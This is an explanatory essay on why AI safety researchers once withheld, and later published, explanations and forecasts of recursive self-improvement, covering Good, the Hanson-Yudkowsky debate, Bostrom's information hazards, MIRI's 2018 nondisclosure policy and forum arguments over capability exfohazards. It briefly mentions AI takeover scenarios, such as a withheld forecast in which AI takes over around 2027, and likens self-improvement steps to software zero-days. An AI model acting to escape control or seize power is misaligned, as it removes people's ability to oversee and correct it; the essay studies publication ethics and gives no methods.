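# How AI safety researchers went from withholding to publishing forecasts of recursive self-improvement

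## Recursive self-improvement and the hazards of talking about it

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do that research better. Suppose a company uses an AI model that can write software to improve the code that will train its next model. The model writes a change, tests whether it helps, keeps it if it does, and tries another. The next model is somewhat better at writing and testing code, so when the company gives it the same job, it finds improvements that the earlier model missed or would have taken longer to find. The process is recursive even if people supervise every step, because each gain in ability goes into the work that produces further gains.

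An intelligence explosion is a period of rapidly accelerating AI progress driven by recursive self-improvement. Recursive self-improvement can also occur without an explosion if each round yields less than the one before, in which case progress continues at an ordinary pace or gradually stops. Developers are already relying more on AI for AI research. According to *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), that feedback might produce an explosion under certain conditions.

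AI safety researchers, who work on preventing advanced AI from causing serious harm, worry about this loop partly because it could leave people very little time to notice and correct a mistake. But warning others about it is awkward, because telling them that the first company or country to close the loop could pull far ahead of the rest also gives them a reason to try. People had argued openly about the intelligence explosion for decades, but between about 2018 and 2023 many of these researchers thought it could be harmful to publish certain results, or to explain in public how AI might speed up its own development. By 2025 some of the same people were publishing scenarios of that process with specific dates and numbers.

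### Open discussion before 2018

*AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) traced a forerunner of recursive self-improvement to lectures that the mathematician John von Neumann gave in 1949 about machines that build other machines. Von Neumann thought that a machine below a certain level of complexity could only build simpler ones. Above that level, the process could become "explosive", with each machine building others of higher potential than itself. In 1951, Alan Turing expected that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers. By 1959, the statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on early computer designs, was describing a machine good enough to design an even better one.

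Later writers usually quote the version Good gave six years afterwards in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). It opens with the claim that "the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine", meaning a machine that far surpasses any human in all intellectual activities. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good attached a condition, that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, objected in his 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity* that Good had not pursued the most disturbing consequences, since such a machine would not be humanity's tool any more than humans are the tools of rabbits.

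Good wanted the subject discussed openly. Muehlhauser records that in 1970 Good said he raised it mainly in the hope that people would have thoroughly discussed the implications and safeguards by 1980, and that he proposed an association for that purpose.

A much more detailed argument took place on blogs in late 2008. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, disagreed about whether an AI could improve itself so quickly that a single system would come to dominate the world. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) contains the posts. MIRI released the book under a licence that lets anyone share it non-commercially.

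Yudkowsky's case started from history. Natural selection built human brains, and human brains built science and technology, but brains have done little to redesign natural selection, and science has done little to redesign the brain. In an AI that could rewrite its own design, the part doing the designing would no longer be fixed. He compared the difference to two ways of holding a bond. If an investor spends the interest each year, the total collected grows in a straight line, y = m·t, where t is time and m is the yearly payment. If the investor uses the interest to buy more bonds, the holdings grow in proportion to their own size, dy/dt = m·y, where m is now the interest rate, so they grow exponentially. Yudkowsky used these equations to explain why past trends are a poor guide to a future that contains a feedback loop the past did not. He did not believe that solving such equations would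 describe a real self-improving AI.

Yudkowsky also gave examples of the loop failing. An optimizing compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster, can work on its own code, but after one boost in speed it has nothing left to improve. An early AI program called EURISKO could modify its own rules of thumb, including the rules for modifying rules, but it too eventually stopped finding useful changes. Yudkowsky concluded that a self-improving AI should either flatline or improve extremely fast, which the debate's slang called going "foom". He thought improvement at a pace people could comfortably follow was unlikely, because it would require diminishing returns of exactly the right strength.

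Hanson replied that tools for improving tools were nothing new. In the 1960s the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart led a team that set out to build software to make its own members more productive, and in 1968 the team demonstrated the mouse and working hypertext. Despite this excellent head start, it never became dominant, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson argued that most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and that the small ones accumulate across a large community of builders and users. He expected AI progress to be similarly gradual and widely shared. He also distrusted Yudkowsky's concepts, which nobody had tested on more familiar cases, and preferred those of growth economics. Yudkowsky answered that growth economics assumes the human brain never gets bigger, faster or better designed, and so leaves out the one thing in dispute.

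Neither man changed the other's mind much. Engelbart's history is decent evidence that a loop of improving tools is not enough for a sudden takeover. It is weaker evidence about a system that can redesign its own thinking, a case for which there was little evidence of any kind in 2008.

Five years later, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) tried to restate the dispute in terms that someone could eventually check. He called the central unknown the "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much intelligence an AI gains by using its intelligence to improve itself. He illustrated it with a quantity from nuclear physics called k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron in a pile of uranium produces by splitting atoms. The reaction dies away if k is below one and grows if k is above it. In the first human-made chain reaction, in Chicago in December 1942,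 k was 1.0006 and the neutron level doubled every two minutes, slowly enough for Enrico Fermi's team to watch it and shut it down. It grew this slowly because a small share of neutrons emerge late. If k had been 1.0006 without counting those neutrons, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second.

Yudkowsky then described three possible worlds. If the equivalent of k for AI is below one, each reinvestment yields so little that progress converges on a limit, which he called the "intelligence fizzle". If it is slightly above one, AI gradually raises the growth rate of the whole economy, which gives people some chance to react. He attributed roughly this view to Hanson, who had predicted an economy that doubles every month to every year. If it is well above one, an AI can quickly rewrite its software or obtain far more hardware, and an intelligence explosion follows. Yudkowsky favoured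 this last case, mainly because the evolution of human ancestors did not seem to have needed exponentially more effort for each further gain in brainpower. He added that he was not arguing by analogy, since uranium atoms are not intelligent.

In the 2013 paper, Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could say when an intelligence explosion would occur. "I don't know which decade and you don't know either," he wrote. He wanted outside researchers to work on the problem and make their results accessible to the general public, but announced that MIRI would send its own work first to a private mailing list for qualified researchers. He gave the quality of the research, not any danger in the ideas, as the reason for the list.

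### How true information can do harm

The vocabulary for such dangers already existed. In *Information Hazards* (2011), Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, defined an information hazard as a risk arising from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. He sorted these hazards partly by what passes from one person to another.

A data hazard comes from specific details, such as a blueprint for a thermonuclear weapon or the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without the details. Bostrom's example is the idea of using a fission reaction to make a bomb, which may be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs to work out the rest. Sometimes such a developer needs only a demonstration that the thing is possible.

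An attention hazard can arise when someone draws attention to an especially potent idea or piece of data, even one that is already "known". This is the least intuitive of Bostrom's categories and the most important one here. A person looking for a way to do damage has a great many options, most of them useless, and libraries may hold published material on all of them. Public discussion that dwells on one option shortens the search. If a government's experts talk constantly about defence against viral weapons, they may be telling an enemy that viral weapons are the promising place to look. Bostrom therefore considered it a mistake to assume that discussing an already public idea can do no further harm.

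The same reasoning applies to AI, though Bostrom's cases mostly involve an adversary who wants to hurt someone, whereas a company that hurries to automate its own research may only want to make a profit or cure cancer. Bostrom's category of "development hazard" covers this case, in which progress in a field produces capabilities with bad consequences even without any particular enemy or rival. Good's argument has been in print since 1965, but an executive or a minister could still go through a whole career barely thinking about it. A vivid new account might change that even if it contained no new idea.

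But attention hazards also count against secrecy. Bostrom warned that clumsy attempts to suppress a discussion often backfire, because an adversary who discovers the attempt may infer that the idea is valuable. His example was *Spycatcher*, which he described as a rather dull book that became a bestseller after the British government tried to ban it. His paper catalogues hazards without claiming that a hazard settles whether to publish, and it expressly leaves aside how serious the harms are and how they compare with the benefits of information.

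Online forums on AI safety shortened "information hazard" to "infohazard", and the short form came to suggest something that hurts whoever learns it. In the post *Don’t use ‘infohazard’ for collectively destructive info*, Yudkowsky asked people to keep the word for that unusual case, a mild example of which is a spoiler for a half-read novel. He chose "exfohazard" for information that harms the world if it spreads, even though it may well help the person who has it, and gave the DNA sequence of smallpox as an example. Any danger in explaining recursive self-improvement is of this second kind, and is also an information hazard in Bostrom's broader sense.

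### Four levels of disclosure

People who argue about whether to "talk about" recursive self-improvement often have quite different disclosures in mind. At least four need separating:

- The bare claim that an intelligence explosion is possible. Good's 1965 paragraph contains this and little more.
- The mechanism, meaning an account of which improvements feed into which others and why the gains might grow or shrink. Much of the 2008 debate was about this.
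- Numerical estimates, such as the date when AI will match human researchers, or how many months would then pass before it far exceeded them.
- Usable technical methods: a training procedure, an algorithm or a piece of code that an engineer could apply to make an AI system more capable.

The hazards differ by level. A usable method resembles Bostrom's data hazard, and one competent reader is enough to cause harm. An account of the mechanism could be an idea hazard while it is new, especially if it directs developers to a step they had neglected. The bare claim has long been familiar, so repeating it is unlikely to create more than an attention hazard. Numerical estimates are harder to classify. They give an engineer very little to build with, but a forecast that something will happen within three years matters much more to an investor or a government than a statement that it could happen.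 A researcher can therefore withhold technical methods and publish estimates, or do the reverse, without being inconsistent, and evidence about the effects of one kind of disclosure does not automatically apply to another.

### When any one person can publish

Even a group that agrees on all these distinctions may disagree about a particular release, and then its most optimistic member decides for everyone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) called this the unilateralist's curse and described it with a simple model in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. Several well-meaning, equally careful people each estimate the value of an action, such as publishing a discovery, and act if their estimate is above zero. The estimates contain random errors. If the true value is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, one person alone will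 wrongly go ahead about 16 percent of the time. If p is that probability, the chance that at least one of N people goes ahead is 1 − (1 − p)^N, which is about 50 percent for four people and 97 percent for twenty.

A wartime case shows how this can happen. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that uranium fission could produce a chain reaction and an enormous explosion, and decided to tell no one. When war broke out, he confided in colleagues because he thought the Germans were probably working on a bomb. According to Bostrom and colleagues, this set off Britain's atomic bomb project. Rotblat later came to believe that he had overestimated the German threat. Bostrom and colleagues did not call his decision a mistake, but they recommended that people in such a position become more reluctant to act alone. A forum reply, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, disputes in its title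 that the curse is very harmful.

The model fits best where a single release is decisive, as with an unpublished technical method. It fits the bare claim of an intelligence explosion rather badly, because Good and many others have already published it. For anyone who repeats the claim today, only the marginal effect of one more publication counts.

### The change in outline, 2018 to 2026

- 22 November 2018: MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018), with its policy of nondisclosure by default, under which results stay internal unless someone makes an explicit decision to release them. The news reached a wider public six days later through Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018).
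- 11 March 2025: *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought.
- April 2025: *AI 2027*, a takeoff forecast, which is a published estimate or dated scenario of how fast AI would go from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it.
- April 2026: a workshop on recursive self-improvement at the International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading AI research conference. The magazine Foom called it the first formal workshop explicitly on the subject, and its organisers expected more than 500 people.
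- 28 August 2026: *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, also from Forethought.

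## MIRI's policy of not disclosing research by default

In November 2018, MIRI announced a policy of nondisclosure by default for most of its research. Researchers would need a reason to release a result, the reverse of the norm in most of computer science. MIRI expected that reason would usually be a specific safety benefit. Nate Soares, then its executive director, signed the announcement, which several colleagues had helped write.

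The research was on alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend. Today's neural networks learn by gradient descent, a procedure that repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside a network to reduce its errors. It works very well, but developers mostly do not understand the inner workings of the systems it produces. In 2017 MIRI began looking for a different foundation that people could understand and direct from the start. Soares did not expect it to compete with gradient descent on speed, and he warned that it would not be able to sort cat pictures any time soon.

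He called the aim "deconfusion", meaning becoming able to think about a subject without constantly talking nonsense. When he was ten, he was confused about infinity and wondered what happens if you subtract it from both sides of an equation. He thought the best mathematicians of 1700 had been confused about it too. He was no longer confused by twenty, because he could learn the better concepts that later mathematicians had worked out. MIRI wanted to work out better concepts for thinking about subjects such as "optimization" before anyone built artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most intellectual work.

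### The five reasons

One of MIRI's five reasons for the policy was that explaining research to outsiders takes time, and its staff felt they had to work quickly. They considered AGI a likely cause of existential catastrophe, and the speed of recent progress alarmed many of them.

They also doubted that outsiders would miss much. Soares thought MIRI's ideas were still at the stage of Michael Faraday's work on electromagnetism, which filled hundreds of pages with notes and diagrams. Most scientists could reasonably wait until James Clerk Maxwell had reduced it to a few equations. Engineers had no use for logical induction, one of MIRI's better-known results, which is a way of assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. Soares also kept meeting people who had read MIRI's papers and badly misunderstood their purpose.

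Another reason for the policy was to help researchers focus. Soares said that researchers put mental effort into imagining how their work will look to other people, and that it is hard to appreciate how much until they have spent a long time in a closed room, having promised themselves that nothing said there will get out soon. He compared this to founders keeping a start-up secret while they build it.

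The other two reasons concerned danger. MIRI worried that its insights might help someone build more capable AI systems, and it had noticed that this worry was making its researchers think less freely. Many of them shied away from new ideas because they usually had not had time to consider where those ideas might lead. They reported that their brainstorming went further at closed retreats. The new policy let researchers discuss an idea with colleagues and judge its safety only when someone wanted to share it outside MIRI. MIRI thought this would help even if most of the fears turned out to be silly. Its evidence was what researchers, including Soares, said about their own thinking, and it offered no comparison of what they produced with and without secrecy.

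Even if its work were harmless, MIRI would have had reasons to write fewer papers, because it wanted to work quickly and stay focused and its ideas were still rough. It could therefore have kept the policy without arguing that publishing was dangerous.

### Interval arithmetic and probability theory

Soares explained the hazard by comparing two pieces of mathematics. Computers normally store a number as a single rounded value, and the rounding errors can build up over a long calculation. Interval arithmetic instead stores a lower and an upper bound, and guarantees that the true answer lies between them. If a quantity is between 4 and 9, for example, the square-root operation returns 2 and 3. Interval arithmetic took careful thought to work out, but it makes no calculation faster, so its inventor could publish it without any risk of speeding up the matrix multiplications on which neural networks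 depend.

Probability and statistics were central to the discovery of machine learning, and researchers still use them to think about their algorithms. But probability theory alone is not enough to build a program that recognises cats in photographs, and an engineer can build one without thinking much about probability.

Soares argued that if MIRI's insights were like interval arithmetic, it should spread them as widely as possible so that the people building powerful AI would adopt them. If they were like probability theory, spreading them widely might do more harm than good. He did not think anyone could reliably tell the two apart in advance, since it is hard to know what ideas will follow five or ten years after an insight. He concluded that MIRI should be conservative and accept potentially very long delays.

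This is a reasonable argument for some caution, but it could justify withholding almost any deep idea indefinitely. Any such idea might turn out like probability theory, and a researcher who has found no dangerous use for one after two years may not have looked long enough. MIRI answered that its future staff would be better placed to decide. It admitted that waiting also gives others less time to build on a result and makes it more likely that someone will waste effort rediscovering it.

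Soares said the hazard would be smaller if deep learning was already on the brink of AGI. A new theory of the foundations takes years to change what engineers build, so MIRI's theory would be unlikely to influence capabilities research in time, and most of its effect would come from applying it directly to deep learning systems. Many people at MIRI thought it at least plausible that AGI would arrive soon, but they disagreed among themselves, and Soares did not want a policy that was safe only if AGI was near.

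MIRI then came to expect AGI sooner. By the start of 2024 it considered it a very live possibility that AGI was only a few years away, and no longer thought it likely to be more than thirty years away. In a poll of most of its researchers in autumn 2023, the median expected wait was nine years and the mean was 14.6, with one outlier at 52. The median is within the five to ten years that Soares had allowed for an insight to bear fruit, so on MIRI's own reasoning the case for hiding slow, foundational work had weakened. This does not hold for results that engineers could apply to existing networks straight away, because those could do harm without a long delay.

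### What MIRI expected to lose

MIRI said it expected the policy to make it harder to attract and evaluate new researchers, since it would have fewer chances to try working with people. Outside researchers would not get useful insights as they appeared, and they and visitors would give MIRI less feedback. Donors would see less of the work and find it harder to decide whether it deserved support. Secrecy would also create administrative work and social friction. Soares was not very worried about slowing down outsiders, and he planned to offset some of the damage to recruitment. He expected most of the other drawbacks to occur in full, and said the drawbacks as a whole were why MIRI had not adopted the policy years before.

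MIRI continued to raise money and hire after it announced the policy. In 2020 it received $4.38 million from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy alone, and it skipped its winter fundraiser, partly because it already had strong support. Six days after the announcement, MIRI (2018) introduced a new hire, Edward Kmett, a well-known developer of Haskell, the programming language in which MIRI wrote much of its code. These facts don't show how many donors or applicants the policy deterred.

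The press treated the announcement as a break with the openness of computer science. Jack Clark, then policy director at OpenAI, told Axios that the step was useful, if only because it would generate data about its consequences. OpenAI had already written in its charter that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its publishing.

People closer to MIRI made more specific complaints in the comments on *On MIRI's new research directions* (Bensinger, 2018), a post sharing the announcement on the forum LessWrong. Ben Pace called the policy a very bad strategy for outreach and for building a field, but thought it made sense for an organisation that wanted only research progress. Donald Hobson said MIRI had forgotten its future trainees, who might join in five years and would want to learn the subject now by reading MIRI's work, even in rough form. A doctoral student whose topic overlapped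 with MIRI's research dreaded spending a dissertation on insights that MIRI already had.

David Manheim had seen the same reluctance in biosecurity, where discussing defences in public is an attention hazard. MIRI was instead worried about disclosing new technical insights.

### Technical results and public warnings

None of MIRI's five reasons for the policy was that talking about an intelligence explosion would bring one closer, though people easily remember the policy as a vow of silence about dangerous AI. MIRI did say that it was not trying to influence the wider field, and stressed in a heading that it "really genuinely" did not mean outreach, but its reason was practical. Outreach already made up a large majority of the work that concern about AGI inspired around the world, and MIRI thought its own staff were better suited to research.

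The announcement itself discussed AI risk openly. Soares wrote that AGI would probably be dangerous if developers built it with methods they could not interpret, and recommended Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which he said a fourteen-year-old could read to skip years of muddled debate. He also invited programmers to four-and-a-half-day workshops on the risks of AI. A year later Shlegeris, then a MIRI researcher, offered to answer anyone's questions on a public forum in *I'm Buck Shlegeris, I do research and outreach at MIRI, AMA*. He said that as a rule he would not run his answers past anyone else at MIRI.

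Jessica Taylor, who did research at MIRI from 2015 to 2017, before the announcement, remembered much broader pressure. In *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*, she wrote that she was discouraged from publishing a blog post estimating when AI would arrive. The argument was that a real conversation on the subject among rationalists, the community around LessWrong, would make AI come sooner. In a follow-up, *Occupational Infohazards*, she added that she was constantly urged to think about the harm of publishing anything about AI, and not about the harm of concealing it.

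Soares disputed parts of this. In comments that appear under *Experimental Two-Axis Voting*, he answered only the passages that cited him personally, and said many of Taylor's claims seemed "rooted in truth, but weirdly distorted". Her account is one person's memory of a very difficult period, written some years later, and it cannot establish what the 2018 policy required. It is still direct testimony that people around MIRI were sometimes cautious about sharing forecasts, which the written policy did not mention.

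### How researchers understood the rule

MIRI let some people work in public. Evan Hubinger arranged before joining that his research would remain public by default, because he believed in collaborating with the wider machine learning community. A reply to his announcement said the policy was meant to serve researchers by removing the pressure to publish too early. It said that if everyone on a project thought it should obviously be public, it should be, without any bureaucracy. A researcher whose work MIRI funded said the policy had no direct effect on them, since they already avoided lines of work that seemed likely to increase risk.

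Kmett also worked partly in the open. After about sixteen months with MIRI, he explained that some of his projects did not work in private because they needed a lot of outside feedback. He said Soares had given him great latitude.

MIRI continued to publish some theory. In 2020 it released work on Cartesian frames, a new way of describing an agent and its surroundings, and infra-Bayesianism, a framework for reasoning when every hypothesis you have considered may be false. But it warned that this public work was not representative of its research as a whole, most of which remained nondisclosed by default.

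The rule could be hard to apply inside a secret project. Thomas Kwa joined a small MIRI team in September 2022, with Soares as a loose mentor. In *Thomas Kwa’s MIRI research experience* (Bird Concept, Kwa and Raemon, 2023), he described an "info bubble" around the project. Members could share their own ideas at their discretion, but needed Soares's approval to share his. Because the project was meant to absorb Soares's way of thinking, members could not easily tell their ideas from his. They would have needed a long conversation about which ideas had come from which before sharing anything, so they had little incentive to share.

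The fear behind this policy was that Soares and Yudkowsky's way of thinking, which was useful for both alignment and capabilities, might spread from the team to other alignment researchers, then to OpenAI, and speed up AI there. One team member later gave an example in which sharing the team's ideas had a 15 percent chance of greatly advancing capabilities, whether or not the project succeeded, while an inexperienced team might have only a 5 percent chance of a big success. If the harm and the benefit were about the same size, the project would do more harm than good on average. But the same person admitted that it is hard to tell a 10 percent chance from a 1 percent chance in such long shots, and that difference is enough to reverse the conclusion.

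Kwa thought the team had been too cautious. He reasoned that its secrets were probably not very dangerous because it was stuck, and that a sudden breakthrough was unlikely. He would have worked in public until the results became impressive and then gone private. Secrecy also kept the team from getting outside feedback, a loss MIRI had predicted in 2018. When the team finally talked to Shlegeris, he found enough problems with its research that Kwa said he would have left earlier if he had heard them earlier.

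Soares remembered the terms differently. He said the team's privacy obligations were to its leader, Vivek Hebbar, and to Hebbar's own judgement, and conceded that the others might not have understood this. He also said he was not confident that he knew anything dangerous. He thought he might have ideas that could speed up capabilities if he tried, but noted that most ideas do not work. Even so, he kept most of his detailed models from the team he was mentoring. Taylor, too, recalled that researchers in her time were told not to ask one another about their projects. This secrecy between colleagues undermined one of the policy's main promised benefits, that people could share ideas freely inside MIRI and worry about danger later.

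### From research to a public campaign

By the end of 2020, the work the policy was mainly meant to protect had stalled. In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the project he had been most excited about had "largely failed", in the sense that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. He did not know whether to blame MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the subject or flaws in the theory, and he did not mention secrecy. MIRI had expected in 2018 that the policy would bring "a significant net speed-up", but slow progress was one of its reasons for giving up the work two years later. This reflects poorly on the policy but does not prove that secrecy slowed the work, which may have been too hard under any policy.

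MIRI spent the next two years looking for better plans, and in 2023 it changed its strategy. Malo Bourgon, its new chief executive, described the new strategy in January 2024. MIRI wanted the major governments to agree to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans, and it would explain its views to a broad audience to help bring this about. Policy and communications would probably take priority over research.

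Bourgon's two main reasons were that MIRI had lost hope that anyone would solve the technical problem in time, and that it had gained some hope in the public, because policymakers and ordinary people had responded to warnings more sensibly than it expected. In March 2023, Yudkowsky wrote an article for *TIME* calling for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large new training runs, and it was the magazine's most visited page for a week. The heads of DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. At a Senate forum Bourgon attended, the majority leader began by asking the guests how likely they thought a doomsday scenario was.

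These reasons reverse MIRI's 2018 judgement that it should leave outreach to others, but they do not include an admission that the hazard argument was wrong. The announcement also included a dissenting note from within MIRI, which argued that research was still MIRI's greater strength over the longer term, and that technical arguments aimed at government advisers and AI companies would do more good than philosophical ones aimed at the public.

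In 2025, Soares went further in arguing for openness, urging people who worried about AI to say plainly what they believed. He described a dinner with an elected official where he had encouraged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest concern they raised was that AI might help Iranians work out how to build nuclear material. The official replied that he had much bigger worries, and named recursive self-improvement and a superintelligence that wipes people out, possibly starting within three years.

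Soares was criticizing a different kind of silence here from the one MIRI had adopted in 2018. He meant people who describe a milder danger for fear of sounding extreme. His example was SB 1047, a California bill that would have more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. Soares had advised its drafters to present it openly as a response to the threat of extinction. The governor vetoed the bill in 2024, and one of the drafters concluded that even the mild version had been slightly too controversial. Soares concluded that politicians had taken it for an ordinary attempt to regulate an industry, since nobody who expected everyone to die would ask for annual reports. He acknowledged that the veto was consistent with both explanations.

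Soares thought he had better evidence from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he and Yudkowsky published in 2025. He said he had suggested it was time for such a book after private meetings with officials in Washington went well. Of about seven national security professionals they asked to endorse it, five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement and one said he had no time. But most people working in AI declined to comment, and no member of Congress who praised the book privately had yet done so in public. Soares added that success in 2025 would not prove that bluntness would have worked in 2023. His evidence suggests that important people will listen to a blunt warning, but it does not show whether some of them will then decide to build the technology faster.

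MIRI had once disclaimed outreach, so a book aimed at the best-seller lists was a very large change in its communication policy. But MIRI could publish such a warning and still keep its technical results private.

Soares continued to defend that kind of privacy. In spring 2023, the year MIRI turned to the public, he published *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*. Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network. Soares supported it, and guessed that the field was not yet close to insights that would significantly advance capabilities. But he expected it to stumble on such insights before it became good enough to make AI safe, and he wanted researchers to start working in private before then. He suggested a network of people at different organisations who would share freely with one another and promise not to use what they learned to advance capabilities.

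A reply applied this to recursive self-improvement. To test whether an AI keeps its goals while it improves itself, a researcher might build a small self-improving system in a closed environment. Any technique that made the experiment work would also help someone who wanted to build such a system recklessly outside a closed environment. Another commenter objected that interpretability is largely tool-building, and that tools get better when thousands of people use them and complain. He would accept capabilities arriving six months sooner if everyone could then look inside their own models.

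After MIRI published its 2024 strategy, someone asked why it treated communication as so separate from research. A member of its communications staff answered that what the public needed to hear was far from the research frontier, and that reporters mostly asked questions such as why people could not just unplug a dangerous AI. She admitted that MIRI had not been good at explaining its research, partly because communicating is hard and partly because "we were/are keeping our work secret on purpose".

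## Holding back explanations of how an intelligence explosion would work

MIRI's 2018 policy covered its own technical results and left its staff free to explain how an intelligence explosion would work. Over the next five years, several people in the field held back parts of that explanation anyway. Most of them followed no written rule, so their own statements are the best evidence of their motives. Some feared that a good explanation would speed up AI. Others worried about being wrong, found the subject hard to write about, or wanted more time to check their work. These reasons can look the same to an outsider, but only the fear of speeding up AI concerns information hazards.

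### Dates and forecasts

Daniel Kokotajlo, later the lead author of *AI 2027*, published the essay "What 2026 Looks Like" in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. He wrote an imaginary history of 2022, assumed it was true, wrote 2023 on that basis, and continued year by year. He predicted that by 2025 developers would care less about making models bigger than about letting them run longer before they answered, and that useful AI assistants would arrive in 2026. In *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, Collier (2026) went through the essay with him and found it frighteningly accurate, though Kokotajlo conceded that he had probably been wrong about a flood of AI propaganda.

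Kokotajlo's essay contains very little about recursive self-improvement. In its forecast for 2024, AI helps engineers design computer chips, with an effect that is "small but growing". Kokotajlo had planned to continue the story until it reached a singularity, extinction or utopia, but the published story stops at 2026. When he introduced *AI 2027* on LessWrong four years later, on behalf of the AI Futures Project, he said he had "chickened out".

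He had already explained himself more fully in a comment he posted on the original essay after ChatGPT appeared. When he wrote the story, his median guess for when AGI would arrive was about 2029. In his unfinished draft for 2027, AI takes over, and he expected a singularity between 2027 and 2029. He stopped working on the draft because he found takeover difficult and confusing to write about and wanted to publish the rest first, and he never went back to it. He suspected that many readers who thought AGI was more than twenty years away had found the story plausible without noticing where it was heading, and he wanted to state publicly what he really expected.

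Kokotajlo therefore withheld a dated scenario that would have explained little about the mechanism, since he had barely written about the explosion itself. He did not say that publishing it would have been dangerous, and someone who feared that would be unlikely to have announced the dates in a comment. He knew the argument that publishing such work could be dangerous, because in 2022 he gave feedback on another organisation's policy about it.

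"Chickened out" sounds more like nerves, and Kokotajlo has described ordinary reasons a forecaster might be nervous. He told Collier that a full story is much less likely to be true than a few specific claims. In *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)*, an interview with the journalist Jasmine Sun, he said people avoid writing scenarios partly because nobody can later criticise them for thoughts they never wrote down. He also thought dozens of people could have written the 2021 essay just as accurately but were busy with their jobs at AI companies, nonprofits and universities. He was talking about forecasters in general, so these remarks only hint at the reasons for his own decision.

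Kokotajlo mentioned to Sun another scenario, which he wrote while working at OpenAI and which never became public. While working through it, he realised that once one company was in the lead and starting an intelligence explosion, the companies a few months behind would have an interest in raising a fuss about safety and calling for regulation. This observation is about company politics and would not help an engineer build anything. Kokotajlo did not say why the scenario was private, or how much it contained about dates and mechanisms, so the fact that it stayed private is not evidence that he feared a hazard.

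Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, posted a draft report on LessWrong in 2020 but asked readers not to share it widely in a "low-bandwidth way", for example by putting its main charts on Facebook or Twitter (*Draft report on AI timelines*, 2020). The report estimated when developers would be able to train transformative AI, meaning roughly AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. In *Two year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), Cotra recalled her main estimates as a chance of about 15 percent by 2036 and a median of about 2050.

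Cotra gave two reasons for wanting to limit how people passed the results on: the draft might contain errors, and its conclusions did not yet reflect Open Philanthropy's institutional view. Neither reason had to do with hazard. She did not withhold the estimates or the reasoning behind them, since anyone who followed her link could read the report and its Python model. She had also arranged for readers to see other people's forecasts for the model's inputs. At least one forecaster built on her work. Kokotajlo later said he had been looking at it when he projected the size of future models for his 2021 essay.

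Jessica Taylor's experience at MIRI was different, because the stated reason for keeping a forecast private was that publishing it would be dangerous. In *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*, she recalled the argument that a real conversation about AI timelines would make AI come sooner. She also recalled that people tried hard to persuade her that she was endangering the world by talking openly about AI "in the abstract", without describing any new algorithm. She later published forecasting work similar to the post she had been discouraged from writing, and invited readers to judge for themselves how dangerous it was.

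### Mechanisms

In spring 2023 a LessWrong reader asked why nobody had published a proper model of an intelligence explosion. The economist Tyler Cowen had just asked for the leading attempt at a refereed paper that used a formal model to show that the risk from AGI was high. In *Where's the foom?*, the reader compared this with earlier scientific scares. In the 1940s, for example, physicists at Los Alamos could at least calculate whether an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. The reader wanted a simple, concrete model of some central step in an intelligence explosion, which governments, lawyers and insurance firms could examine. People had written millions of words about the subject on forums, so the reader thought Cowen was perfectly justified in asking why no such model existed.

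Some of the replies had nothing to do with danger. One commenter pointed out that the Los Alamos calculation relied on physics, whereas there is no general science of intelligence for calculating the risk from AGI. Another thought that talking to people often works better than a single comprehensive document, because they get stuck on different parts of the argument. But this commenter also claimed to have many more ideas about how an intelligence explosion would happen, and said that sharing them would be "a capability exfohazard".

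Another commenter explained this reluctance by saying that spelling out detailed ways for an AI to use its abilities to gain more ability felt like publishing "zero-days". A zero-day is a software flaw that the maker has not yet fixed, often because the maker does not know about it. Publishing the details helps attackers as well as defenders. The commenter thought that many of the systems people depend on are full of such flaws, and that these systems survive mainly because nobody clever enough to exploit the flaws has chosen to.

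The commenter was willing to outline how an intelligence explosion would work, and wanted to withhold only the specific steps that someone might carry out. In all explosive growth, some resource produces more of itself, as neutrons do in a nuclear chain reaction. Explaining that pattern seemed safe, and if it was not, it was too late to hide it.

Security researchers can usually tell a software maker about a flaw privately, wait for a fix, and then publish. The comparison is less reassuring for an intelligence explosion because no single maker could fix the flaws it would exploit. The commenter saw this difficulty and warned of a "bad time" if a safeguard needed democratic support but ordinary voters could not understand any version of the explanation that was safe to spread. The commenter called it foolish to publish workable instructions for causing a disaster until voters everywhere demanded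 protection, and hoped instead to encourage powerful people to do the right thing even if they lost their positions.

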